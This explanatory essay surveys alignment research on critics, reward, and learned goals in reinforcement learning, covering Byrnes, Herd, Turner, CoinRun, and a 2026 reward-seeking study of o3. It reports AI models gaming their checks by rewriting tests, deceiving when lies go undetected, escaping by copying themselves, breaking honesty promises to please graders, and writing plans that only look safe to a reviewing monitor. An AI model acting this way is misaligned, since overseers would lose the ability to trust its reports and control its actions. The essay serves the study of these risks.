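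Suppose an agent is comparing product reviews for a user. After sorting them, it asks itself why it did so and recalls that the user wanted to know whether the product was good. The same habit could lead it to ask why it follows users' requests at all. Herd thinks it might settle on a harmless answer, such as that its goal is to follow instructions, or a dangerous one, such as that it can supply its own goals without people.

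One commenter replied that people can question why they get thirsty but can't reason themselves out of thirst. Developers train models heavily to follow instructions, so that tendency might be just as hard to reason away. The question remains open because Herd found no experiments that directly tested how reasoning about goals changes them. He explored such reasoning in one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, which could produce many of the arguments but needed substantial prodding. His claim that value mechanisms are absent is also stronger than the evidence allows. Nobody builds them in, but in *Steering subsystems* he had accepted that a system could develop something similar through training, and the steering results from Qwen3-8B suggest a partial example.

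Herd now favours a combination of methods that mostly or entirely avoid reinforcement learning for alignment and make following instructions the agent's central goal. One of these methods, from *System 2 alignment* (2025), is to review an agent's plans before it acts. A separate copy of the model could compare each plan with written rules and check for changes in the agent's goals. Herd expects such reviews to delay dangerous reasoning rather than prevent it indefinitely, because developers may cut corners and a capable agent might learn to write plans that only look safe.

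Reading written goals could become harder if agents keep learning after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), which Herd wrote with several colleagues, considers an agent that notices a conflict between being helpful, harmless and honest, and decides to put one first. Today, a model usually loses such a conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent with a lasting memory could save it and act on it for months. If the memory is a text file, people can read the conclusion and delete it. If the agent stores it by changing its weights, people would have to find it in the weights before they could delete it, and it may not be in a single place, such as the critic in Herd's original proposal.

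## Byrnes's argument about brain-like AGI and its reach to language models

Steven Byrnes, whose plan for editing a critic Herd endorsed, expects an AI with a brain-like critic to be dangerous unless its designers solve an open problem. He studies brain-like AGI, a future artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan by the same main algorithms as the human brain, and classes it as an actor-critic system with a model of the world. He considers today's language models much less dangerous. Developers train many of them without a critic, which might seem to explain the difference.

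### Byrnes's model of the brain

*Two subsystems*, a post in Byrnes's introductory series that he last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Like a neural network with random weights, it is useless until it has learned something. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has built-in circuits for things like pain, hunger and sweetness, and supplies the reward.

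In this model, a decision has four steps:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or the start of a movement.
2. Learned predictors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, estimate what the thought will lead to. One may predict a sweet taste and another a release of stress hormones. A further predictor estimates how good the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence. This predictor is the critic.
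3. The Steering Subsystem accepts the estimated valence or replaces it with its own.
4. If the result is high, the thought persists and can control the muscles. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another.

Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. Nothing pleasant happens on the stairs, so the Steering Subsystem has no information of its own and uses the learned estimate, which keeps him climbing. When he puts the sweater on, the warmth produces a real reward, which replaces the estimate and trains the predictor.

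V(s) is the expected sum of all later rewards, whereas Byrnes thinks the brain's critic predicts something closer to the next real reward, whenever it comes. If the brain added up the pain, a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds should be twice as bad as one that hurt for 20, but he doesn't remember it that way.

The Steering Subsystem can also override the critic. For example, an animal may learn to dislike very salty water and later run short of salt. The learned valence of the water is still low, but the Steering Subsystem can combine the lack of salt with a prediction of a salty taste and make the thought of the water attractive.

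Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature. His work remains a hypothesis. Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that many evolutionary psychologists would reject the claim that the cortex starts out knowing nothing.

Byrnes has changed his mind about how the critic learns. In an older post, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, he suggested that no part of the brain does TD learning. One reason was that, as an animal learns that a light predicts juice, its dopamine response to the light grows faster than its response to the juice fades. He expected the two to change at the same rate under TD learning. He proposed instead that a separate circuit uses supervised learning to predict the coming reward.

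In January 2023, Byrnes added a note to the post warning that it has important errors and directing readers to his introductory series. The series describes the valence predictor as closely related to TD learning, because a new estimate can serve as the target for the previous one.

His argument about AI requires a learned part that evaluates plans before the agent carries them out. Several learning rules could produce one, so the argument doesn't depend on which version is right. Even if ANCCR were the better theory of dopamine, an animal could still use its learned predictions of reward to compare plans.

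### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes considers an AI that could found a company and run it for years without help. Random actions would never achieve this, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how the AI finds the right actions work in practice. The AI might imitate people who know what to do, or it might want certain outcomes and search for actions that lead to them. He calls this second approach consequentialism.

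Reinforcement learning and planning both search for whatever scores highest, including methods the designers never thought of. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) mentions a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A more capable AI, rewarded when a person is happy, might drug that person by force.

A reward for honesty has a similar problem because it can punish only the lies that someone detects. Suppose an honest report earns 0.5, a successful lie earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. If people detect one lie in ten, lying earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so training favors it. Detecting half of all lies would reduce the average to 0, but a lie that nobody could detect would still earn 1.

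In Byrnes's model, people also learn by reinforcement, yet most are not ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts in the Steering Subsystem. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but this gives them no reason to follow the queue's rules or care about Ahmed. Byrnes argues that people tend to care about both because innate circuits make kindness and fitting in rewarding. A brain-like AGI would need something similar in its reward function, and nobody knows how to write it.

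Byrnes thinks the task is possible. He guesses that the human genome does it with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and that the reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as what they visibly do. He also disagrees with people who expect a superintelligence to care only about outcomes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend cares about how they act, and an AI might have such preferences too.

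The game examples are good evidence that reinforcement learning exploits mistakes in a reward function, but weaker evidence about a system that understands what its designers meant. Byrnes replies that understanding what people want is not the same as wanting it. That is true, but his main example of a powerful learner of this kind is the human brain, and people usually do care about each other. His argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that caring about others requires special reward circuits. He points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behavior, and expects people to have similar ones.

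### Which parts of the argument need a critic

Several different problems contribute to Byrnes's pessimism, and only some of them involve a critic.

| Part of the argument | Does it need a critic? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The reward differs from what the designers want | No | Training that increases reward |
| Goals generalize wrongly | Only in Byrnes's version | More than one goal that fits the training |
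| The agent chooses plans by expected value | It needs something that does a critic's job | An estimate of a plan's worth before the agent acts |
| Values change during use | No, but a critic makes such learning easier | Learning that continues after release |
| Nothing separates final from instrumental wants | Partly | Credit that reaches earlier steps |

One of Byrnes's examples of a badly specified reward is an AI that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, and replaces the tests with ones that always pass. Suppose two of eight programs pass, one because it works and one because it altered the tests. GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73. A critic could learn to expect reward after such tampering, but the mistake is in the reward.

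*Foom & Doom 2* describes the problem of goals generalizing wrongly as a mismatch between the critic and the reward function. An agent has to use its critic to judge a new plan because the reward hasn't arrived yet, and the critic has learned only from familiar situations. Suppose the agent considers copying itself to another computer. Its critic gives the plan +5 because making backups has worked well before, but the reward function would give it −10.

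With most plans, the agent would try the action, receive the −10 and correct its critic, but if the action is letting a copy escape, the correction comes too late. Byrnes therefore thinks wrong generalization matters mainly for irreversible actions and for experiences that an agent deliberately avoids, as people avoid addictive drugs.

Wrong generalization can happen without a critic. If the cheese is always on the right, a rat could learn to turn right or to go to the cheese, and nobody can tell which it learned until the cheese moves. The problem may matter in more situations for a released language model, because its weights are normally fixed and no reward corrects it after a mistake.

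Choosing plans by expected value is the part of Byrnes's argument that most needs a critic, or something that does a critic's job at run time. In a very short game, a program could follow every possible move to the end and score the result by the rules. Real-world plans are too long for that, so a planner has to estimate how each plan will turn out. A released model doesn't get this estimate from a separate PPO critic, but activity inside the policy might provide it.

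Byrnes concludes from this arrangement that his agent does not choose plans according to the reward it expects. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would cause intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent, because reading about a drug hardly changes his learned valence. Likewise, an AI could know that an action would bring an enormous reward without wanting to do it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has a related view of reward.

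Byrnes sees an advantage in an imperfect match between the critic and the reward function, because a perfect match would make the agent want to seize control of its own reward signal. But if the critic didn't match the reward function at all, the reward function would have no influence over the agent's goals. The designers therefore need the right partial match, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to get it.

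**Values that change during use.** A brain-like AGI would keep learning as it worked. Byrnes compares this to science, in which people generate ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them. New ideas give the agent new options and new ways to understand its goals, so an agent released with good intentions may not keep them.

A policy could also change in this way without a critic, by applying REINFORCE to the rewards it receives in use. But like the rat, such an agent can't easily use GRPO's group mean, so a critic would be more useful to it than to a language model in training.

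TD learning has no built-in distinction between final and instrumental wants. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter, but after a while he found himself reaching for it without knowing why. TD learning can produce this because it passes value back to earlier steps. In the maze, the junctions acquired value from the cheese, but a junction's value doesn't record whether the junction is good in itself or only leads to something good.

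A policy trained by REINFORCE doesn't record why it favors an action either. With a critic, the intermediate step may itself become a goal. When the phone is missing, someone with only a habit repeats the movement towards the pocket, but someone whose critic values having the phone may devise a new plan to find it. The difference could matter for an AI that learns to value money or computing power, which are useful for almost any goal.

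### Why Byrnes treats language models differently

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes asks why an AI produces a particular output as part of some impressive achievement. He thinks 99% of the answer for a language model is that a person would write the same thing in a similar situation. For a brain-like AGI, he thinks 99% of the answer would be that the output is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out, and that its rewards shaped what it wants.

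Pretraining makes this kind of imitation unusually direct. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the network becomes more likely to produce "a". A person who hears a word learns to predict a sound, but saying the word requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat. According to Byrnes, people imitate each other because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

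He supports the 99% with a partly invented example about a difficult proof. The chance of producing it is 10⁻⁵⁰ in a network with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after RLVR. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, the contributions are

pretraining: log₂(10⁻³/10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

later training: log₂(0.3/0.001) ≈ 8 bits

Pretraining's share is about 95%, a little below his estimate. But the share depends heavily on the starting chance, and would be 74% if that chance were 10⁻¹⁰.

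By July 2026, developers were using much more RLVR, but Byrnes argued that language models' abilities still came mainly from imitation. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information about a whole answer, while pretraining provides information at every token. If each token provides one bit and an answer has 10,000 tokens, the reward provides at most 0.01% as much information as pretraining on the same amount of text. Byrnes suggested that RLVR might contribute about this share of the information even if it used half of the training computation. He thought the actual share of computation might be around 20%, but wasn't confident.

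The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives a similar picture with AI researcher Yann LeCun's cake metaphor, in which pretraining is the bulk of the cake, supervised fine-tuning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. It adds that, with agents, reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of computation than the metaphor suggests.

Byrnes also cites experiments in which a model without RLVR could usually solve the same problems as the trained version if it had up to a thousand attempts, though he warns that they used older, open models. NVIDIA researchers found problems that the original model never solved, and concluded that reinforcement learning had created new ways to solve them. Byrnes is unconvinced. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of success is 10⁻²⁰, too low for it to succeed in any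 practical number of attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%, although the model could already do every step.

Training a model to imitate human text doesn't guarantee good behavior. According to Byrnes, the version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023 was trained without reinforcement learning. He regards its misbehavior as recognizably human, unlike the single-minded pursuit of a goal he expects from reinforcement learning.

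Byrnes is more concerned about language models the more RLVR they undergo. Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behavior is nice and would stay nice, 3% is nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and 37% is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback could remove the rude and incoherent behavior, but the raters can't distinguish the two kinds of niceness, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1. RLVR rewards success however the model achieves it, so Byrnes expects it to shift the ratio towards betrayal. Better training tasks could reduce the damage, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it. In July 2026 he called it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RLVR had already caused obvious problems of this kind.

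*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extends this argument. Byrnes thinks that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will. If someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, he expects the method to rely on consequentialism and make them ruthless too.

### The source of behavior and the missing critic

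The contrast between language models and brain-like AGI depends on where an AI's behavior comes from, not on whether it was trained with a critic. If a developer used PPO instead of GRPO in the last stage of training a language model, the added critic would change the advantages, but most of the model's behavior would still come from human text. Byrnes's argument gives no reason to expect this model to be more ruthless.

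Suppose a developer started with random weights, used only REINFORCE, and somehow produced an AI that could run a company. The AI would have no separate critic, but the argument for ruthlessness would still apply in full because all its abilities would come from reward.

Byrnes applies the same principle to borderline cases. If one company trains a model by RLVR and another fine-tunes its own model on text the first model produced, he counts the second model's training as reinforcement learning. The second company used neither a reward nor a critic, but the behavior its model copied was learned from reward.

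A critic may still affect how capable an AI can become. Byrnes says that today's reinforcement learning algorithms work well in games such as chess but fail in many other settings. The brain's combination of a critic and planning can handle rare rewards and long projects. Without a critic, it might be harder to build an AI whose abilities came mostly from reward, but that difficulty would be no reason to trust the goals of such an AI if it were built.

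### Objections and replies in 2026

Victor Levoso, commenting on Byrnes's February post, objected that reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of language-model training, so older evidence about the importance of pretraining might soon be out of date. Levoso also suggested that a model built on human imitation could become a consequentialist with human-like goals, and that a perfect imitation of people would invent new things, as people do.

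Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe learns during that month. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make progress like humanity's, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this selection would have to depend on results, and would gradually replace the influence of the human text.

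This is a serious argument about very long periods of learning, but it doesn't establish how much language models can discover over shorter ones. They have solved open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance conjecture. Byrnes says mathematicians can understand that solution with concepts they already have, whereas a whole new field would require new ones. Even so, imitation has not limited the models to results that people had already found.

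Another commenter asked why companies would use 20% of their computation on a method that provides so little information. Byrnes answered that RLVR makes a small change that is very valuable to them. This answer leads to a stronger objection, raised by a different commenter, that a change containing little information could still determine a model's goals. Pretraining mostly teaches facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Goals and general methods of reasoning may take up very little information but matter far more for safety.

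Reversing the sign of a chess program's evaluation, for example, takes one bit and makes the program play to lose, although it keeps all its knowledge of chess. Information is also a poor measure of how far training moves the weights. GRPO may get only one bit from an answer, but it uses the resulting advantage to adjust the probability of every token in the answer.

Byrnes agreed that facts about bakeries have nothing to do with alignment, but said that pretraining also teaches goal-like behavior. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and a model with tools can act on that plan. He said that real models already provide some evidence of how quickly RLVR wears away the good behavior learned from people, but admitted that he could not work out a limit from first principles. The percentages therefore help explain where a model's knowledge came from, but they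 don't limit how much its goals can change.

The other main dispute concerned the reasoning that models write before they answer. RLVR usually rewards only the answer, so Byrnes would expect heavy RLVR training to make this reasoning drift from ordinary language. Since people can still mostly read it, he infers that RLVR has changed the models much less than pretraining did.

One commenter replied that readable text can be incomplete, use words in altered senses, or fail to reflect the computation that produced the answer. Mathematicians often describe having an insight before they can put it into words, yet they write it up in familiar notation. Another commenter suggested that human language may be an efficient way to reason, in which case even heavy training would be unlikely to move a model away from it.

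Byrnes answered that his claim was narrower. He accepts that a model's reasoning could stay readable while it learns some new ideas, but not while RLVR transforms it completely. He compares this to a teenager who begins number theory and, years later as an expert, writes notes that her younger self could not have understood. He cites AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, as an example of how much reinforcement learning can change a system.

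The reply is reasonable for knowledge, since a large body of new concepts would probably show up in the writing. It is weaker for goals, because an employee who decides to start cheating doesn't need any new concepts and can keep writing notes that colleagues find clear.

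## Whether the choice of algorithm changes the goals learned

PPO and GRPO might lead a language model to different goals from the same rewards, even if PPO makes the model no more ruthless than GRPO does. A policy's goal here means the outcome its behavior seems to aim at, including in situations that training never covered.

### Why the algorithm might not matter

REINFORCE, PPO and Dr. GRPO are all designed to maximize the average reward, so the same policies are best under each. With exact baselines, their average updates also point in the same direction. Using a fixed number, a group mean or a critic with λ set to 1 as the baseline can change the size of the average update but not its direction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does change the average update, but developers can include or omit it whether or not they train a critic.

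Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, extended the argument to Q-learning, which looks very different because it derives the policy from action values. In the "soft" version, the learner maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, and the temperature, τ, sets the size of the penalty. The identity that Xu and colleagues used to link token probabilities to values then becomes

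Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

where V(s) is the soft value of the state. The same weights therefore describe a set of action values and a policy. Q-learning changes them to reduce the squared error between Q and a target. When Schulman and colleagues substituted this equation into that error, its average gradient split into two familiar parts:

gradient of the error in Q = −τ × (policy gradient) + gradient of the error in V

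Reducing the error in Q has, on average, the same effect as a policy-gradient step combined with a step that trains a critic. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for turning right and 0 for turning left, the reference policy chooses each equally often, and τ is 0.5. Both methods then move toward a policy that turns right 88% of the time.

The equivalence has several conditions:

- The objective includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy.
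- The learner chooses its actions with its current policy, instead of learning from old data.
- Only the average updates are equal. Individual updates can differ.
- The error in V has a weight of 1/τ relative to the policy gradient.

The last condition is hard to meet in practice. With τ at 0.01, the weight is 100, whereas Schulman and colleagues normally used 0.5. Training was unstable at 100, so they rescaled part of the Q-learning update to match their usual setting. With that change, Q-learning closely matched the progress of an actor-critic method on Atari games. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) gives a shorter derivation and adds the condition that both methods train to the optimum.

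This result shows that "learning values" and "learning a policy" can describe the same process. But both of its methods estimate value, so it doesn't compare training with and without a critic. The case that GRPO and PPO are equivalent depends instead on the simpler point about baselines.

Some evidence also suggests that different algorithms change a model's weights in similar ways. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested 13 language models and 10 algorithms, and found that the dominant part of the weight change grew along a nearly straight line during training. But different algorithms could still move the weights in different directions, and the study measured weights and reasoning scores rather than goals.

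### Two plans with the same reward

Algorithms that agree on which policies are best may still reach different ones. Suppose a learner writes down a plan before entering a maze, either "reach the coin" or "go right", and then follows it. In every training maze the coin is at the right-hand end, so both plans earn a reward of 1. In a new maze with the coin on the left, the coin plan earns 1 and the other earns 0. Any mixture of the two plans averages 1 in training, but a learner that writes the coin plan 60% of the time averages 0.6 in mazes like the new one.

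Neither plan does better than the other, so the average update is zero, but individual updates may not be. Without a baseline, REINFORCE strengthens whichever plan the learner has just used. With a step size of 0.1, the score of the coin plan rises by 0.04 when the learner chooses it and falls by 0.06 when it doesn't. After 100 mazes, the learner's probability of choosing the coin plan would typically be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. With an exact baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the probability stays at 60%.

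GRPO's group mean is exactly 1 when every attempt succeeds, so it also keeps the share at 60%. A critic that estimated 0.9 would give each success an advantage of +0.1, and the share would wander between about 58% and 62%, unless the program also centered the advantages across the batch. Two methods with the same average update can therefore produce learners with different goals. In this example the difference is due to chance, and neither method consistently favors the coin.

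A penalty for moving away from the reference policy removes this freedom. If the starting model wrote the coin plan 20% of the time, the best policy under the penalty also writes it 20% of the time, because the rewards give no reason to change the ratio. The starting model can also matter without a penalty. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which a model's initial tendencies affect what reinforcement learning amplifies.

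The learner might also follow a rule without writing it down. Two networks could then give identical probabilities to every action in the training mazes but very different ones in the new maze. Both would have the same expected reward and the same penalty during training, so the rule a network ends up with depends on which one it learns more easily.

Training can also stop before a small difference in reward affects the learner's goal. Suppose the coin is on the left in 2% of the training mazes, so that always going right earns 0.98 on average. Aiming for the coin would earn 1 if the learner always found it, but earns only 0.95 while the learner fails to find it in 5% of mazes. Training favors going right until that failure rate falls below 2%.

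*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent whose behavior changed in stages as it was trained by policy gradients to find cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and placed uniformly at random in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. In the final phase it went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped in the middle phase, the agent would have aimed for the corner.

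A critic could affect the outcome here by changing the speed of learning. PPO often learned faster than GRPO when each update used few attempts, so on a small training budget PPO might reach the final phase while GRPO was still in the middle one.

### What the actor and the critic learned in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities but used them to pursue something other than the coin.

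Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper that replicated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Agents also learned proxies in two other tasks. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although neither the reward nor the position of the objects favored color over shape. In the other, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. Collecting keys, a step towards the reward, had become a goal in itself. Byrnes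 would expect this, but it could also happen with REINFORCE, which gives credit to every step of a successful attempt.

All these agents used PPO, so the researchers could test whether the actor and the critic had learned the same thing. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an actor that agreed with the critic should have stayed there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

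| | What it seemed to track |
|---|---|
| Reward | Reaching the coin |
| Critic | Being at the end wall |
| Actor | Moving right |

The actor and the critic probably differ because they have different tasks. Moving right was nearly always good in training, so the actor could do well without knowing how far it had come. The critic had to predict how likely the agent was to finish, and the wall was a good sign that it was about to finish.

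The experiment by Langosco and colleagues is direct evidence that an actor need not take its goal from the critic that trained it. A developer who relied on this agent's critic to predict what the agent would do would have been wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether the critic changed the actor's goal, because they did not train a matching agent without a critic.

A critic like this could do so if training relied on it heavily. Suppose it assigns a value of 0.5 to the middle of a level, 0.9 to the right end and 0.1 to the left end, and this time a coin worth 1 is on the left. The table shows the errors for an agent that takes one long step left or right, which ends the level.

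| First step | TD error on that step | TD error at the end | Advantage of the first step, λ = 0 | Advantage of the first step, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the coin | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Right, to the wall | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Training favors the coin when λ is 1, but when λ is 0 it favors the wall until the critic corrects its estimates, which could take a long time if such levels are rare. This bias would push every run in the same direction, unlike the random drift between tied plans.

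Another experiment shows that the learning algorithm, in a broad sense, can affect the goal. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an algorithm called ACE on the same problem. Its agent trained on levels with the coin on the right, kept learning on the test levels without rewards, and generalized correctly to the coin. However, the agent had the advantage of seeing the changed levels, and the study didn't test critics.

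### Turner's argument about reward

Besides the coin and the right-hand end, a learner might aim at the reward itself, which also fits the training. It would then reach the coin only because doing so increases the reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against assuming that reinforcement learning produces such agents.

Turner argues that a policy trained with methods such as REINFORCE and PPO need not come to aim at reward. The training program uses the reward to scale an update that strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The policy doesn't normally receive the reward as an input, and it can earn high rewards without representing reward. A policy rewarded for collecting coins may therefore learn to pursue coins, or just to move right.

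The argument is much the same with or without a separate critic in training, because the policy never takes the critic's predictions as input. In an online exchange, a commenter who otherwise disagreed with Turner said they knew of no important safety difference between PPO and REINFORCE, except that PPO works better.

The commenter's main objection was about systems that plan, such as AlphaZero. With enough search, the program reaches the real end of the game, where the rules determine the result and errors in its estimates no longer matter. Such programs give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, because the search counts only the win. On this view, the network just stores the results of earlier searches, and the whole system does aim at reward.

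Turner replied that learning an evaluator from rewards and then searching with it does not make a system pursue the reward signal. The system might instead pursue something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He agreed that reward would be the target if the system relied mainly on searching directly for high reward.

This disagreement depends largely on how many steps ahead the search can go. In a short game it can reach the true result, so the objection is convincing. With the long plans that concern Byrnes, the search has to stop at an estimate, and the planner pursues whatever the critic rates highly. In CoinRun, the agent's actor ran through the wall, but a program that searched a few steps ahead and chose the state with the highest estimated value would have stopped there. Neither would have gone for the coin. The same training run could therefore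 lead to two different goals, depending on whether developers used the critic at run time.

An agent trained without a planner can still learn to plan. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food in large simulated arenas without giving them a separate model of the world. The agents still developed a memory for food patches and some implicit planning. If a language model developed something similar, Turner's distinction would depend on what the internal planning compared, not on the name of the training algorithm.

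### What training favored in 2026 experiments

Turner's argument leaves open how often reward does become a model's goal. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) rewards good work, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves like one whose goal is to do the task well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

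Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking its promise to be honest. If the model's only goal was to finish the task, or only to be honest, the documents about the grader should have made little difference.

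The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar, though less consistent, across 14 coding evaluations in which the documents described style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Sensitivity to the grader grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

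These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. They also suggest that more training may not always fix a bad proxy. The cheese-seeking agent came closer to the intended goal as it trained, whereas o3 became more likely to follow the grader when it conflicted with what the developers wanted. If a critic speeds up learning, it could help in the first case and do harm in the second.

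The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run rather than different algorithms, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to draw any conclusion about critics from the contrast.

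Other researchers are trying to explain why some traits spread during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several training pipelines and models. The paper's published summary doesn't mention critics. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training should favor reward-seeking, and suggests that more varied training makes it more likely. This is plausible, because finding out what the grader wants helps in almost any task, while going right works only in some mazes.

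A related approach, in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts. Selection depends on the covariance between the trait and success, and transmission covers changes in the trait itself. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a certain phrase, and 60% of those answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. The covariance between the phrase and the reward is

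0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05

If the covariance between a phrase and reward is positive, training makes the phrase more common, even if it did nothing to help. For two plans in a maze that earn the same reward, the covariance is zero. Researchers trained a model with GRPO on grade-school maths problems and followed three internal features, whose initial correlations with reward were positive, negative and about zero. A feature's initial correlation was associated with the direction in which it changed, but not with the details of its path.

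The equation also gives a simple way to describe what a critic could change. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the covariance as it was:

Cov(r − b, z) = Cov(r, z)

where z is the level of the trait. A critic with λ below 1 can alter the covariance between the trait and the advantage if its errors are related to the trait, as they were in the example with the wall. Researchers could measure this during training, before any difference in behavior appeared.

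### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without a critic and then compared the resulting goals on tasks unlike those in training. Wei and colleagues came closest. They compared closely matched PPO and GRPO runs that started from the same policy, but they measured only task performance, and two models with equal scores can have different goals.

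A suitable experiment could reuse that design with a deliberately ambiguous task. For a small agent, this could be CoinRun with the coin on the right in nearly every level. For a language model, it could be programming problems in which passing the tests and doing what the user asked almost always coincide. Researchers would train four versions from the same starting point:

- Dr. GRPO, with no critic
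- PPO with a separate critic and λ at 1
- PPO with a separate critic and a lower λ
- PPO with a critic that shares the policy's weights

They would then move the coin, or present the language model with problems where the tests conflict with the user's request. Højmark and colleagues' method could show whether any version had become more sensitive to its grader.

If only the version with a lower λ differed from Dr. GRPO, the likely cause would be errors in the critic's estimates. A difference that appeared only when the critic and policy shared weights would suggest that the cause was what the policy's network learns from predicting reward. Adding a search program that uses the critic at run time would test the reply about planners separately.

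The researchers would have to compare versions with equal training rewards as well as equal numbers of updates, since o3's behavior changed so much during a single run. They would also need many runs. Suppose the share of levels in which an agent goes for the coin typically varies by 15 percentage points between runs of the same algorithm. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of a difference would be

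√(2 × 15²/10) ≈ 6.7 points

so the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about 13 points. That is affordable for small game-playing agents but expensive for large language models.
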